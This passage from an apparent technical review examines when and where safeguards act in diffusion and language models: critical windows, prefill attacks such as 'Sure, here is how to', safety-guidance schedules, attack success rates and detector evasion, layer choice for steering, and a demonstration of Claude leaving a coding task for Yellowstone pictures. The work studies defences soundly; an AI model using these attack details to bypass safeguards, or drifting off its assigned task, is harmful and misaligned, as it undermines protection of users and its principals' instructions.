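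T_before = (1 − ε)^(1/h)

T_after = ε^(2/h)

Here t is the share of tokens masked. With ε = 0.1 and ten differing positions, the window runs from 99% masked down to 63%. With 100 differing positions, it runs from 99.9% down to 95.5%. A refusal and a recruitment leaflet differ at almost every position, so on this model the choice between them would be made in the first few per cent of generation. Real models can word both in many ways, which probably widens the window.

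Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, show that the width of the window also depends on the kind of noise. They study a family of artificial datasets, each made up of a very large number of random strings of length d. The fraction of noise levels that are informative about which string the model is heading for is of order (log d)/d for masking noise and √((log d)/d) for random substitutions or Gaussian noise. Ignoring constants, these fractions are about 0.7% and 8% for strings of 1,000 tokens. If real text behaved similarly, a safeguard that acted at only a few steps could miss the window much more easily in a masked model.

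Windows can also be long. Li and colleagues describe solving a mathematics problem as a random walk in which a strong solver steps in the right direction with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. Telling the two apart takes a number of steps proportional to 1/Δ², however long the solution is, so halving Δ makes the window four times as long. By the same logic, a leaflet that differs from a harmless essay only through a gradual slant in its wording may have no short window in which to intervene.

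### Safe and harmful responses

For harmful requests, Li and colleagues assume that a chatbot has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that the first k tokens of a harmful response almost never match anything the safe mode could have written. If the leaflet is 260 tokens long and k is 5, then after the last 255 tokens are cut off, the remaining five are enough for the model to write the leaflet again. If all 260 are cut off, the model starts over and produces refusals and leaflets in its usual proportions, so the critical window is the first five tokens.

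The window can also come partway through generation. In a demonstration by Anthropic, its model Claude suddenly switched from a coding task to looking at pictures of Yellowstone. Li and colleagues model this the same way, except that the two modes behave identically until Claude turns to the pictures.

An attacker who uses a prefill supplies the window's contents. The model continues from the opening as if it had written it, and the probability that the continuation comes from the safe mode follows from Bayes' rule:

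P(safe | opening) = w_s · p_s(opening) / [w_s · p_s(opening) + w_h · p_h(opening)]

Here w_s and w_h are the overall probabilities of the safe and harmful modes, and p_s and p_h are the probabilities that each mode produces the opening. When Li and colleagues prefilled Llama 3.1 8B with more and more of the phrase "Sure, here is how to", the chance of a harmful response rose sharply after a few tokens.

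The formula also shows why training on corrections, meaning responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, should help a model recover. Suppose the modes are equally likely and half of all harmful responses begin with a particular opening. If one safe response in 1,000 begins that way, the chance of recovery after that opening is 0.2%. If training raises that to one in ten, the chance is 17%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that such training helps much only if the safe mode produces these openings fairly often.

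The two-mode model is a plausible account of when harm begins, but the detector that Li and colleagues built from it worked poorly. They compared the probability of a response under the ordinary Llama model with its probability under a copy trained not to refuse. A response that is much more likely under the copy should come from the harmful mode. With false alarms limited to 1%, the detector caught at most 10% of the attacks in any of seven categories, and none in two of them. A small classifier that used the model's activations caught between 66% and 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that the detector did badly because the retrained copy was a poor stand-in for the harmful mode.

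### From windows to interventions

The theorem applies when a model regenerates its own degraded outputs by its ordinary procedure. A safeguard changes that procedure, so it may move the window. Handke and colleagues tested this with classifier-free guidance in EDM2, measuring how uncertain the image's class remained at each noise level. When they applied guidance throughout generation, the model resolved much of that uncertainty at higher noise, and therefore earlier, than without guidance. The shift was large for classes such as the tiger shark, which the unguided model already settled early, and largely absent for classes settled at low noise. A safeguard that works through guidance could therefore shift the window that an engineer measured without it.

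An intervention can also produce unfinished images unlike noised versions of the model's normal outputs. The theorem does not guarantee that such an image will keep its new content once the safeguard switches off. A strong intervention may even overwrite a feature after its window has closed. Insertion curves test this for a change of prompt, but the forward-reverse experiment does not, because it keeps the prompt and the model fixed.

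The theory also does not help with choosing a layer. It treats the whole computation behind a denoising step or a token as a single operation, so it does not distinguish steering at layer 5 from steering at layer 25 during the same token. Distinguishing them requires experiments that alter the activations at each layer.

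## Safety guidance and detection at different steps of image generation

Bandara and colleagues suppressed nudity in only part of the denoising process and found that doing so in the first few steps blocked the most attacks and did the least damage. Designers of image safeguards have nevertheless disagreed about when to act. Some delay the safeguard to protect the composition, some apply it only at the start, and several newer designs determine at each step whether to apply it. The safeguards also differ in strength and in what they change, so the results rarely isolate the effect of timing.

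### Three schedules

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a safety term to classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes an extra noise prediction for a text that lists unwanted concepts, and the sampler pushes away from it:

guided prediction = D(without prompt) + w · [D(with prompt) − D(without prompt) − μ · (D(unwanted concepts) − D(without prompt))]

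SLD sets the weight μ separately for each element of the prediction. The weight is zero wherever the prompt already leads far enough away from the unwanted concepts, and it is zero everywhere during a warm-up period. The four published settings, from weak to maximum, have warm-ups of 15, 10, 7 and 0 steps, in a process that usually takes 50 steps.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detect-and-Guide*, explain the warm-up by noting that safety guidance in the early steps can change the image severely and reduce its quality. But the delay also reduces safety. Bandara and colleagues found that half of the concept energy for unsafe content had passed after 14% of denoising, which is as long as the seven-step warm-up. The two weaker settings wait even longer. Comparing the four settings does not show how much the delay reduces safety, because guidance also gets stronger as the warm-up gets shorter.

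Before image generation starts, SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares the prompt's tokens with a set of directions that represent unsafe concepts, and moves the risky tokens away from those directions. The generator uses this filtered prompt in the first steps and the original prompt afterwards. The further the filter has moved the prompt, the longer the generator uses the filtered version, up to about ten steps.

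This schedule covers the steps that set the layout. The original prompt then guides generation for about 40 steps. The insertion curves from Sammani and colleagues suggest that this is enough for a feature that settles late, such as an extremist emblem, to return.

*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents ANT, a training method that leaves the early steps alone and acts in the middle and late ones. The paper argues that the early steps move noise towards a plausible natural image, and that interfering with them damages the picture's structure. ANT therefore trains the model to reverse the direction of guidance in the later steps, so that a prompt for the unwanted concept pushes the image away from it. The paper reports that ANT removes both single and multiple concepts better than earlier methods.

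ANT's results seem to conflict with the nudity experiment, in which suppression in the middle third of denoising blocked few attacks. But that experiment suppressed the concept's contribution, whereas ANT pushes the image away from the concept. A strong push can alter features that have already formed, as Tinaz and colleagues found when they restyled images halfway through denoising. ANT's results are evidence that starting late can work, but they do not show that it works better than an equally strong push that starts early.

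### Letting the unfinished image decide

A fixed schedule can start too late for one image and disturb another that needed no correction. *Detect-and-Guide* replaces the warm-up with a detector. The detector uses a few tokens, tuned on eight annotated images, to make the generator's cross-attention highlight nude people. During generation, guidance acts only on the highlighted regions, and more strongly where the signal is stronger. If the detector finds nothing in the early steps, the composition develops normally.

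*SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also locates unsafe regions at each step. It smooths the location map over time, giving 70% of the weight to the current step and 30% to earlier ones, and then changes how the prompt influences those regions. On a standard set of risky prompts, a nudity detector made 586 detections with unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1, 212 with SLD at its medium setting and 55 with SafeCtrl. The score for how well images matched their prompts hardly changed, from 31.65 for the unprotected model to 31.54 with SafeCtrl. SafeCtrl differs from SLD in its training, use of regions and timing, so any of these could explain the improvement.

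*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes DSC, an add-on for SLD or SAFREE that chooses between three actions at each step. It can suppress the unsafe content, apply a milder correction that protects the rest of the prompt, or add nothing and leave the original safeguard to work alone. To choose, it scores each possible correction g using a direction h that represents what the image should keep:

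unsafe pressure = ½ · [1 + cos(g, unsafe direction)]

preservation = ½ · [1 + cos(h, harmless direction)]

overlap = max(0, cos(g, h))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. DSC considers only corrections with a preservation score of at least 0.80 and an overlap of at most 0.56. It also requires a minimum coverage of the image. From those that qualify it picks the one with the highest unsafe pressure, and if none qualifies it adds nothing. The milder correction removes part of the overlap:

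g′ = g − γ · (⟨g, h⟩ / ‖h‖²) · h

The factor γ reaches 1 when the overlap reaches its limit, at which point the correction no longer pushes against h at all.

DSC's correction stays at full strength for the first 72% of the steps, then fades. In a 50-step process, it starts to fade after step 36, is at half strength by step 43 and never falls below 15% while active. The underlying SLD or SAFREE safeguard continues on its own schedule.

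The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three sets of prompts that other researchers designed to elicit nudity. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, so lower values indicate more realistic images.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) | FID | Match on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
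| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 | 30.36 |

The percentages are attack success rates. DSC lowered them greatly. It also made the images more realistic, as measured by FID, but they matched their captions slightly less well. With Safety-Guided Flow, another recent add-on, the success rates on MMA-Diffusion were 29.7% for SLD and 42.3% for SAFREE. Five doctoral students rated images without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated 15.3% of the images from SLD with DSC and 13.1% of those from SAFREE with DSC as unsafe, close to the automatic scores.

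The gains were smaller on a broader test that included hate, violence and illegal activity. With SAFREE, DSC cut the average share of inappropriate images from 15.3% to 8.8% according to the automatic classifier, but only from 13.0% to 10.7% according to human raters. It added 0.16 seconds to a generation time of 4.9 seconds.

Timing may account for part of this improvement. Replacing DSC's rule for strength and fading with SAFREE's default raised the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 16.7% to 49.2%. Replacing any one of the other four components raised it less, though still to at least 39.4%. But the rule controls both how strong the correction is and when it stops, and *Decoupled Safety Control* doesn't compare different starting points for the fade. The results therefore support adapting the correction to the image, but not the specific figure of 72%.

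### A schedule learned by trial and error

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, called a policy, to choose the strength of each intervention. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Theirs acts at every fifth of 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, which makes nine interventions, and at every fourth of 28 steps on Stable Diffusion 3. It receives summary statistics of the unfinished image and the predicted noise, a safety score and a memory of earlier steps. It then outputs a strength a between 0 and 1:

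new prediction = usual guided prediction − 3a · d

The vector d includes only the elements of the noise prediction that the prompt and the unsafe concept shift in the same direction, and it uses the smaller of the two magnitudes for each. It leaves elements that they shift in opposite directions unchanged.

The policy is rewarded when the safety score improves between interventions, and penalized for strong interventions and for moving the image far from its normal course. It receives a further reward at the end for a safe, attractive image that matches the prompt. Improvements in the safety score count up to ten times as much late in generation as early, because late scores are more reliable. This weighting may lead the policy to underuse the early steps, where an intervention often has more effect, although the final reward discourages this.

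Han and Lee also varied how often the policy acted. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 17% of images were unsafe when it acted at every step and 21% when it acted at every fifth, while the time per image fell from 4.35 to 2.05 seconds. At every sixth step, the unsafe share was 34%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the unsafe share rose from 17% at every third step to 23% at every fourth and 31% at every fifth. They attribute these increases to unsafe content developing further during longer gaps between interventions. That is plausible, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5, going from every fifth step to every sixth removed only one of nine interventions and also moved the remaining ones to different steps.

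The policy left 17% of images unsafe on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when given prompts designed to bypass safeguards, compared with 20% for both SAFREE and SLD at its maximum setting. It tied with SAFREE at 21% on ordinary unsafe prompts. Its advantage was much larger against an attack that began partway through generation. The researchers started with a harmless prompt, then at a chosen step switched to a prompt for nudity and altered the unfinished image to make an unsafe result more likely. They tested this attack with 200 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

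| Start of the attack | No safeguard | SLD, maximum | SAFREE | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 44% | 22% | 21% | 19% |
| After 15 of 50 steps | 60% | 51% | 62% | 28% |
| After 25 steps | 72% | 58% | 68% | 33% |
| After 35 steps | 65% | 61% | 63% | 48% |

The first figure for an attack without a safeguard is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 68%. At step 15, SAFREE did no better than no safeguard, as expected for a method that filters the prompt before generation starts. The policy kept responding, but after 35 steps it had little time left to correct the image. The attack also altered the image directly, so the high rates in the unprotected column do not show that a prompt alone can introduce nudity so late.

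The practical value of this defence is doubtful, because someone who can alter an unfinished image usually controls the computer that runs the generator and could delete the policy. The experiment is more informative about how late in generation a safeguard can still recover from unsafe content.

### Positions inside a diffusion transformer

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, are diffusion transformers, which use a transformer for denoising instead of the older U-Net. Safeguards do not always carry over from one model to another. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted SAFREE to both models. The share of unsafe images fell from 45.7% to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but rose from 24.7% to 30.1% on FLUX.1 Dev.

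The paper's own method, SafeDIG, steers activations with a sparse autoencoder. It can pull an activation towards the autoencoder's reconstruction (Blend) or push it away from harmful features (Repel). An appendix reports that steering at later timesteps made images safer and changed them more. However, "timestep" there seems to mean the number of steps run, so this is probably not evidence for acting late. The appendix also reports that images became safer at later timesteps with no steering at all, which would make no sense if "timestep" meant the moment of steering. The best configuration it reports is Repel at strength 0.6 with 50 steps.

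The claim also rests on one figure of example images, apparently for one prompt about a zombie apocalypse. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace the effect to particular timesteps. Their evidence can therefore help in choosing where in the network to intervene, but not at which denoising step.

To choose a position, SafeDIG compares activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for something harmful. It then scores each combination of a position and a steering operation before training any autoencoders:

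score = α · meaning + ρ · binding + η · stability − ξ · cost

The meaning term measures how closely the difference in activations matches a text embedding of the harmful category, and the binding term measures how closely the same difference matches the representation of the image being generated. Stability is high when the steering update varies little between prompts and steps. The cost term grows with the size of the activation, the running time and the steering strength. The weights α, ρ, η and ξ sum to 1. SafeDIG uses the combination with the highest score.

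Xue and colleagues compared three positions in FLUX.1 Dev: the text encoder, which processes the prompt; a double-stream block, which processes text and image tokens separately but lets them exchange information; and a single-stream block near the output, where the tokens form one sequence. They trained the autoencoders on six categories of harm, adapted them to sexual content with a small sample, and generated ten images for each of 4,703 prompts.

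| Position | Unsafe images, sexual content | Unsafe images, all categories | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten | Image disturbance (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | – |
| Text encoder | 12.9% | 20.5% | 56.0% | 1.4 |
| Double-stream block | 11.8% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 6.4 |
| Single-stream block | 14.7% | 24.4% | 60.1% | 11.9 |

Steering worked best at the double-stream block. According to the paper, this is because harmful ideas have begun to shape the image there but are not yet mixed with visual detail. On adversarial prompts, steering there lowered the unsafe share from 15.5% to 13.3%, while steering at the other two positions raised it slightly. The paper tested only one block in each part of the network, so the best depth within each part remains unknown.

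None of the positions reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts. The steering would therefore have made little difference to someone willing to try ten times to get a violent poster.

The complete SafeDIG system did much better, with 11.5% of images unsafe and 38.0% of prompts producing at least one unsafe image. A version without the autoencoder steering also beat steering at the best fixed position, with rates of 16.9% and 46.5%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the position well. The paper calls what remained in that version "risk-aware routing", and an appendix mentions a rule for allowing, cleaning up or dropping prompts based on their similarity to unsafe concepts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from filtering prompts.

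An image can also be harmful because of the words in it. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues found that safeguards built for visual content failed to keep slurs and insults out of the text in images, and damaged harmless text as well. They fine-tuned only the layers that generate text in images, using pairs of images that were identical except that a harmless word replaced the offensive one. Training only those layers helps preserve the rest of the image.

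This approach is well suited to text in images. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, traced the content of such text to less than 1% of a diffusion model's parameters, all in attention layers. Violence may not be traceable to such a small set of layers, because it depends on objects, poses and the relations between them.

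### Detecting unsafe images before they are finished

A detector that stops generation early saves the remaining steps, but it has to classify an image that is still partly noise. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that does this for several generators. Most current generators denoise a compressed representation of the image and convert it to pixels only at the end. FlowGuard uses a linear formula, fitted to each generator, to turn the unfinished representation into a rough picture of 128 by 128 pixels. It then removes fine detail, which contains much of the noise, and passes the result to a classifier shared by all the generators.

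At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard classified between 86% and 91% of images correctly on the five generators used in training, and between 74% and 89% on four others. An ordinary detector for finished images flagged every picture as unsafe at this step. As the images became clearer, FlowGuard's average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flagged images that are unsafe, rose from 0.75 at the earliest step shown to 0.95 at the last.

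Yang and colleagues achieved good performance at late steps by training the classifier on nearly finished images first and gradually adding noisier ones. A version trained without this progression reached its best F1 score, 0.78, around steps 20–25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, even though the image was almost clean by then. A detector's accuracy at one step therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy at another unless its training covered both.

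FlowGuard still made substantial errors at step 20. It missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL. Its reported precision and recall, and the make-up of the test set, imply that it would have stopped about 8% of the safe images from Stable Diffusion 3 and 21% of those from PixArt. These images came from prompts in a toxicity collection, so the rate for everyday requests may be lower. But FlowGuard is designed to check several steps and stop if any score crosses the threshold, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

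FlowGuard's main reported savings are in the conversion to pixels, where its linear formula cut the time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and reduced peak memory use by more than 97%. Stopping an image at step 20 would also avoid 30 of its 50 denoising steps, or 60%. Across a whole service, the saving in denoising would be small. If one request in 20 led to an unsafe image and the detector caught 90% of them, correct stops would save about 2.7% of all denoising.

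If a company only wants to block unsafe images, early detection mainly saves a little computation. The user sees nothing until the image is finished, so a check at the end protects them just as well and is more accurate. The company could stop only the most obvious cases early and leave the rest for the final check. Early detection matters more when the safeguard is meant to redirect the image, because by the time the content is easy to recognize, the composition may be hard to change.

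How early a detector can work also depends on what it reads. Han and Lee do not use the noisy image directly, but estimate the finished one by subtracting the predicted noise:

estimated image = [current image − √(1 − ᾱ) · predicted noise] / √ᾱ

Here ᾱ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at the current noise level. Even these estimates did not pass a CLIP similarity of 0.90 to the finished image on all three generators until about step 35 of 50. Internal signals can be informative sooner. Tinaz and colleagues used them to predict the rough location of objects during the first step. At that stage, however, such signals may reflect the prompt more than the eventual content of the image. If so, an early detector adds little to a check of the prompt.

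There is less evidence on evasion for detectors than for guidance. FlowGuard's tests did not include prompts designed to evade it. Han and Lee used attacks on the unfinished image to test the small safety detector that informs their policy. The detector missed 4% of unsafe cases in normal generation, 9% when the attack was designed without accounting for the detector, and 17% when it was designed to account for both the detector and the policy.

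## Choosing the layer at which to steer a language model

A chatbot safeguard has to act at some depth in the network, just as an image safeguard has to act at some denoising step. Suppose an engineer has computed a direction associated with refusal and wants to add it while a 32-layer chatbot processes the request for a recruitment leaflet. Leaving aside which tokens to steer, the engineer can add it at any of the 32 layers, or at any of 4,960 combinations of three layers. Many researchers steer at a middle layer by default. Others pick the layer where a probe detects the concept most accurately, and some newer methods score each layer from the model's activations.

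### What later layers do to a change

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream. A vector αv added at one layer therefore changes the final vector at that token position in two ways:

change in final vector = αv + sum over later layers of (output with steering − output without steering)

The term αv is the direct effect. The stream carries the added vector to the end of the network, where it makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. The sum is the indirect effect, which arises because the later layers receive an altered input. Steering after the last layer leaves only the direct effect, so it can favour particular words but cannot change how the model processes the request. Steering at an early layer changes the outputs of many later layers, which can strengthen the steering or cancel it.

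*Stories in Space* (2026) describes a case in which later layers cancelled the effect of steering. Steering at a single early layer, where probes were close to their most accurate, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, audio and images, towards joy, anger or sadness at each of its 28 layers in turn. They scaled the strength of the steering to the size of the activations and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the resulting text. Steering had almost no effect at layers 0–5 or 25–27. It worked best at layer 17 for anger, 18 for joy and 20 for sadness.

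### Where a feature can be read and where it can be changed

Choosing a layer by probe accuracy assumes, plausibly, that a model is easiest to change where the relevant information is easiest to find. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, ranks layers by probe accuracy and steers the top few. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already found evidence against a similar assumption about editing a model's weights. They compared where a model seems to store a fact with where an edit can change it.

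"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model knew. To locate a fact, the researchers added noise to the subject's name, restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then used ROME, an editing method, to write a false answer into the weights of one layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts that seemed to be stored there (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

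These figures are less striking than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to explain. But other editing methods gave similar results. Hase and colleagues also designed a version of the task to resemble their method for locating facts. Location did predict success in that version, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

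Wang and colleagues found a similar gap for steering. They trained probes to recognise emotions and compared the best layer for reading an emotion with the best layer for steering it in three models. They also proposed a rule for predicting the best steering layer:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The model must have formed the concept, and enough layers must remain to act on it.

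| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Layer predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 16 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

Steering Qwen at layer 27 raised the probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15. The paper's headline 26-fold gap is between steering at layer 27 and steering at four layers together. The gap between layer 27 and layer 18 alone is about sevenfold, measured on only 30 prompts.

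The rule predicts the best layer less accurately than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues fitted θ and τ separately for each model, and the rule still missed by nine layers on MiniCPM. However, that model may be a poor test of any rule. Steering four of its layers towards joy had no detectable effect, so its best layer is uncertain.

Probes can also be accurate at layers where steering does nothing. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes that were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa instead proposes scoring layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output projection to an intermediate vector to see which token it makes most likely. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which this token is already the correct answer. For four of five groups of tasks, including arithmetic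 and analogies, steering at the highest-scoring layer achieved at least 99.7% of the largest possible effect. For geography, the highest-scoring layer was 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

The logit lens suits measuring the direct effect, because it shows how well an activation already lines up with the output, but the indirect effect can also be strong. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. On one Llama model, adding such a vector at layer 4 produced correct answers 88% of the time, but the logit lens ranked the answer among its top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time, even at layer 32.

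These results may differ because Billa's directions represent an answer, such as "Paris", which the model can output straight from a late layer, while a function vector is more like an instruction that later layers have to carry out. Refusal may be closer to an instruction. In a small demonstration by Billa, steering for refusal worked at the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but steering "London" to "Paris" failed at the middle layers of two other models.

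When steering at an early layer has no effect, the problem may be the direction used rather than the layer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions in activation space that most affect later computation. This raised steering scores by a median of 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama, with the largest gains in early and middle layers. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

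Choosing a better layer may not help if the unwanted feature is entangled with something useful. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes detected certain errors by a language model answering medical questions, but adding a fixed direction to the model's activations did not correct them. The probe's confidence in a case had almost no correlation (−0.002) with whether steering helped. About 88% of the signal that marked one type of error overlapped with computation required for the task.

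### Scoring layers without trial steering

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, introduced a score that needs no trial steering. It reuses the activations collected to build the steering vector, which come from pairs of examples with and without the behaviour. The difference between the two activations in a pair is that pair's displacement, and the steering vector is the average displacement. The score adds two terms:

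separability D = B / (B + W)

directional consistency C = average cosine similarity between the displacements and the steering vector

B measures how far apart the two groups of activations are along the steering vector, and W measures how much the activations vary within each group. D is close to 1 if the groups barely overlap, and C is 1 if every displacement points the same way.

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al., 2026) scores a layer by how widely its displacements are spread. It rescales the activations to make layers comparable, treats each displacement as a point, and finds the shortest tree that connects all the points with straight lines between pairs of them. The score is the tree's total length, and the method picks the layer with the highest score. Adding the same vector to every displacement doesn't change the length, so the average displacement affects the score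 only through the rescaling.

A small example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose activations are single numbers and there are three pairs of examples:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations with the behaviour | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.5, 2, 3.5 |
| Activations without it | −1.5, −2, −2.5 | −0.5, −2, −3.5 |
| Displacements | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 7 |
| Steering vector | 4 | 4 |
| Separability D | 0.96 | 0.73 |
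| Consistency C | 1 | 1 |
| LayerNavigator score | 1.96 | 1.73 |
| Tree length before rescaling | 2 | 6 |

In both layers, each group's average is 2 away from the midpoint, so B is 2² = 4. The variance within each group, W, is 0.17 in layer A and 1.5 in layer B. LayerNavigator therefore picks layer A. TopoSteer picks layer B, even after rescaling changes the tree lengths to about 1.0 and 2.6.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this reversal is general. If the activations spread out while the group averages stay the same, the tree gets longer and separability falls. The proof explains why the scores conflict, but not why a longer tree should make steering more effective. Both scores measure the activations at one layer and leave out what later layers do with the added vector, so only experiments can show which is the better guide.

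Their experiments used six persona tasks, sets of yes/no questions about traits such as conscientiousness. They built the vectors from about 700 pairs of examples per task and tested them on 100 others. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the trait. The last row averages the results across all five models for steering one, two or three layers at once.

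| Model | No steering | Separability only | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.73 | 72.79 | 70.46 | 73.79 | 72.79 | 72.79 |
| Llama-8B | 77.62 | 79.73 | 80.04 | 81.26 | 83.44 | 82.70 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.26 | 61.12 | 63.88 | 64.30 | 64.86 | 71.77 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.24 | 85.91 | 85.58 | 85.60 | 85.84 | 85.72 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.68 | 82.78 | 83.10 | 83.42 | 83.24 | 83.23 |
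| All models, one to three layers | 75.3 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 81.5 |

Choosing the layer by separability alone worked poorly. On Llama-8B it did slightly worse than choosing a layer at random, and on Qwen-3B it did worse than no steering. On the two larger Qwen models, steering a single layer gained less than one percentage point, however the layer was chosen. These experiments tested persona, not safety, and none measured whether a model refuses a harmful request.

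TopoSteer's advantage over LayerNavigator depends on the variant. The "unit length" variant rescales every displacement to the same length before building the tree. Across the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, it beat LayerNavigator ten times, tied once and lost four times. The standard version won seven times, tied once and lost seven times. This result is awkward for the theory, because Nguyen and colleagues argue that other scores do not capture the differences in length that the unit length variant removes. In the example above, this variant would give both layers a tree of length zero. With several dimensions, it favours layers where the displacements point in different directions, which LayerNavigator's consistency term penalises.

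Most of the variant's advantage comes from Qwen-3B. To steer this 36-layer model towards conscientiousness, the variant chose layers 33–35, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21–23. The matching answer had a probability of 84.86% with the later layers and 51.58% with the earlier ones. Steering that close to the output can have little indirect effect. It may mainly have corrected a general bias towards "yes" or "no", which would improve the score without making the model's longer answers more conscientious.

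The comparison also does not fully separate the effect of the layer's position from the effect of steering strength, because each layer received its own average displacement with the same multiplier, and these vectors may differ in length. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little, although steering several layers made some models' text less fluent.

### A different layer for each prompt

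A fixed layer may suit some prompts better than others. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) studied this in *Where to Steer*, using 13 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each prompt, they steered at seven strengths and fitted a line to the difference in log-probability between the desired and undesired answers. The slope, which they call steerability, measures how strongly the model responds to steering.

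Picking the best layer for each prompt in hindsight raised average steerability by 55% on Llama and 86% on Qwen compared with the best fixed layer. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one on Llama and 6.5 on Qwen.

Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict which layer to steer from the prompt, because a safeguard must select a layer before its effect is known. With ordinary steering vectors, steerability rose 19% on Llama, from 1.26 to 1.50, and 12% on Qwen, from 1.49 to 1.68. These gains are far smaller than those from choosing the layer in hindsight, but they persisted when the researchers added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Prediction added less than a second per prompt, and GPT-5.5 rated steered and unsteered text about equally for fluency, repetition and coherence.

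Gadgil and colleagues also used the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset to test whether steering made safe responses more likely relative to unsafe ones. On Llama, steering at a fixed layer did so for 47.7% of examples, and its average effect was close to zero. Steering at the predicted layer raised the share to 55.9%. On Qwen, the share rose from 66.7% to 69.0%. Steering at the predicted layer still failed on 44% of examples on Llama and 31% on Qwen.

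Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extended the idea to several layers. For six persona traits on Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, they tried all 4,960 combinations of three layers on every test prompt. They then trained a network to rank the layers from the prompt alone. Steering the three layers it ranked highest achieved 93% of the best possible gain on Llama and 66% (95% interval 51–78%) on Aya. These figures exclude prompts on which the unsteered model already gave the matching answer a probability of at least 99%.

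A simpler system often did as well as the ranking network. It predicts whether "yes" or "no" matches the trait and uses one of two fixed sets of three layers accordingly. When Nelwan and Wicaksono gave both systems a check that stops adding layers once they no longer help, the simpler system matched or beat the ranking network in 19 of 24 comparisons. But finding its two sets took 155 times as much computation. In a test with three layers and equal computation, the simpler system won all 12 comparisons on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama.

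Much of the benefit of choosing layers for each prompt therefore comes from knowing which answer to push towards. For a safeguard, the equivalent is knowing whether a request is harmful, and a system that could detect this could refuse without steering. The choice of layers still matters, because in all 12 settings tested, a prompt's own best layers worked better than those of another prompt with the same matching answer.

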